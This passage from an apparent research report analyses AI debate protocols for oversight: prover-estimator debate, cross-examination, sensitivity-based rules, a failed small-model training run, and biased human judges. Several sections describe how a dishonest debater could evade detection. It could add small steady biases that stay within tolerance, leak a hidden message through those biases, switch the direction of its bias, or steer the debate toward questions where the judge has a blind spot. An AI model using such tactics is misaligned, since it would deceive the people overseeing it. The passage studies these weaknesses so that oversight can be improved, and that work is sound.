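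In a comment on that post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. The stability condition rules out conjunctive arguments and proofs in which every step must be correct, and she said the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post. She would also like a protocol that can tell when debaters would notice a false step if there were one, so that an honest debater could use a long and fragile argument that it understood well. Irving agreed with her comment. In their paper, he and his co-authors suggest that debaters might write mathematical steps in a form that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate only for the less exact claims.

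Barnes's objection seems right, and it limits how useful the result is for the chains in this report. The objection is less damaging for evidential chains than for conjunctive ones. In the original outage example, the update is still the more likely cause if any one of the three items of evidence is worthless, but not if any two are. When the question is only which answer is more likely, that chain works like a majority vote among three, with a ρ of 1.5, compared with 7 for the seven-step plan.

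### Stopping the debate at one number

A second kind of rule lets an opponent challenge a single stated probability. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed this version of debate in 2024, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the steps under the name "debate with cross-examination". The debaters argue about what a long written procedure, such as a set of instructions that a team of people might follow, would conclude. The procedure can involve chance, since people don't always give the same answer. One debater claims that it would end in "yes" at least two thirds of the time.

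At each step, that debater states the probability of a particular result, given the results so far. If the opponent accepts the probability, a random draw with that probability decides the result and the debate moves on. Both debaters contribute to the draw so that neither can rig it. If the opponent never objects, the last result is the verdict. But the opponent can stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability. The judge then repeats that step many times and compares the stated probability with how often the result occurs. The debater who stated it loses if the two are too far apart and wins otherwise.

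This would deal with double-counted evidence if suitable records existed. In the outage example, the rules would require a figure for the error logs that takes the timing into account. If the debater still said 20% instead of 53%, the opponent could stop the debate there, and the judge could check that one figure against the records without working out how the correction affects the rest of the chain.

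The proof requires much more precision than people could provide. The allowed error depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors along the way. At the lowest sensitivity that Holland and colleagues' theorems cover, the judge has to detect an error of 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points, and the formula for the number of repetitions gives about 20 million. Checking a figure to within five points would take only about 400 answers, but the proof would not guarantee the verdict at that precision. Some questions, such as how a particular virus first reached people, can't be repeated.

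Cross-examination avoids obfuscated arguments, but it requires the debaters to write out every step in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the resulting argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Recursive debate was meant to avoid writing out the whole argument, but this also allows mistakes to stay hidden.

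### Small biases that don't change the verdict

Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use the tolerance to push every stated probability slightly in a chosen direction without making any of them wrong enough to lose. At the lowest sensitivity, a bias below 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points, changes the debater's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. Small exaggerations can multiply and ruin an evidential chain, but this protocol is restricted to procedures whose final answer is not very sensitive to small errors.

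The judge can still learn something from the bias that the debate was not supposed to settle. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who also wants to blame poor maintenance could win honestly on safety while choosing and presenting evidence that suggests neglect. In their mathematical model, the leaked information grows with the number of steps and with the square of the bias. At a bias of 0.04 points, with each step close to even odds, revealing the hidden message clearly would take roughly a million steps or more. In an ordinary debate, the choice of which true facts to mention is probably the bigger concern.

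Their partial remedy lets the opponent also dispute the average error over a run of recent steps. Honest sampling errors tend to cancel out over a long run, while a steady bias does not. The average error needed to prove a violation shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so it is ten times smaller for a run of 100 steps than for a single step. Under the new rule, an unbiased debater with a correct claim wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater with a steady bias above the limit wins less than 1% of the time. By their formula, a run of 256 steps is long enough to catch a bias of 0.04 points. However, the judge has more to check, and the theorem covers only a steady bias, so a debater might escape detection by changing the direction of the bias partway through.

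### Doing without stated probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of stable arguments without requiring either debater to state a probability. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, the judge decides whether one last subclaim is true.

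In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The first debater says two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is actually false, at most half do, so the debater must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. Checking a random paper from the claimed two thirds will therefore expose a lie at least a quarter of the time (1/6 divided by 2/3). But if the debater says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one wrongly counted paper is enough to reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules allow the opponent to reject such a narrow majority without finding that paper.

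Li and colleagues show that the stability multiplier ρ also determines how hard a lie is to catch. In a single round, the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of reaching a false subclaim. ρ is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 100 for 100 necessary steps. Over three rounds of splitting, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 64 for the majority, but may be as low as 1 in a million for the necessary steps. In the majority case, about 190 repeated debates would give a 95% chance of catching the lie. By comparison, checking every paper in a three-level argument with 99 papers at each split would require checking 970,299 papers.

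This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two other ways. Its guarantee holds for each individual question, not just on average, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, a good estimator has to adapt to its prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, which complicates training.

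Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better. Fragile arguments therefore take a lot of work to check under any such protocol. A more robust argument, if one exists, can avoid that work, but step-by-step probabilities can't, however well calibrated they are.

### The one attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate with real models. Both players began as copies of a small Llama model with one billion parameters, and they debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger AI models replaced the human judge and voted on whether the final subclaims were true.

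Learning failed, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% during up to 100 rounds of training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In one sample debate with a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave each one a probability near 50%. Training an eight-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days and also produced no clear improvement.

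Guan and Hou rightly do not regard this as a refutation of the theory, because their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They also say that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, which is harder to accept because they list small models among the likely causes. The estimator learned directly from the judge models' verdicts on subclaims, not from the game's rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether those rewards would teach an estimator to be honest. It does show that the theory assumes two difficult skills, splitting a question sensibly and assigning reasonable probabilities to the parts.

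### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

Each of these protocols leaves the judge with a small question, such as whether one regional result holds up. Repeating the question can average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that people make in the same direction every time. Charlie Steiner raised this problem in another comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Suppose people always rate unpleasant claims as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so it could lead the debate to an unpleasant but true one. The estimator would then lose if it gave the true probability and the judge got the answer wrong, but if it predicted the judge's mistake, it might contradict its other figures. Irving replied that such biases can make the method unsafe even before the debate rules apply.

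Irving proposed a partial solution in 2025. It assumes that people answer all but a small share of questions correctly, though nobody knows which ones they get wrong. The opponent may choose a category of questions, no larger than that share, and overrule the judge on all of them. The prover wins only if its argument still holds whichever answers the opponent changes. In theory, if both sides have unlimited computing power, a prover can win exactly when its argument tolerates that many errors.

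The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. Suppose people answer 99% of everyday questions correctly, and the other 1% require combining dependent probabilities, which they always get wrong. A trained debater might end every debate on a question of that kind. If the limit is 1% of everyday questions, the opponent can overrule the judge on every such probability question. This is safe, but it also prevents honest arguments from relying on those questions. If the limit is 1% of the questions that actually come up in debates, the opponent can overrule only that 1%, while the judge gets nearly all of them wrong.

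Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer toward subjects on which the judge has a blind spot. Voudouris proposes a jury of people as a partial remedy, but warns that this works only if their errors are relatively uncorrelated. When jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make it worse.

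If nine jurors are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right 73% of the time. But people often make the same mistakes about probability. In Thompson and Schumann's blood-test experiment, only 32% of students rejected the defence's fallacy. If nine such students voted without talking to each other, a majority would reject it only about 13% of the time. Voting improved accuracy in Carro and colleagues' panels, but their questions were about unfamiliar technologies and were not designed to exploit a common error in reasoning.

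Debate designers could avoid some of these errors by choosing the final question carefully. A judge who counts past cases is less likely to make the usual mistakes about probability than one who has to decide whether an estimate of 20% is reasonable, although the debaters might still choose misleading records. When there are no past cases to count, a panel of judges might all share the same bias.

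The theorems treat the judge as a mathematical function, so they cannot show how often people would make such mistakes. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, calls for experiments with human participants in prover-estimator debate. It also suggests making small changes to what participants see and measuring how much the outcomes change. That would test stability in practice, including for arguments that meet the mathematical definition of stability but contain a question people answer differently when it is reworded.
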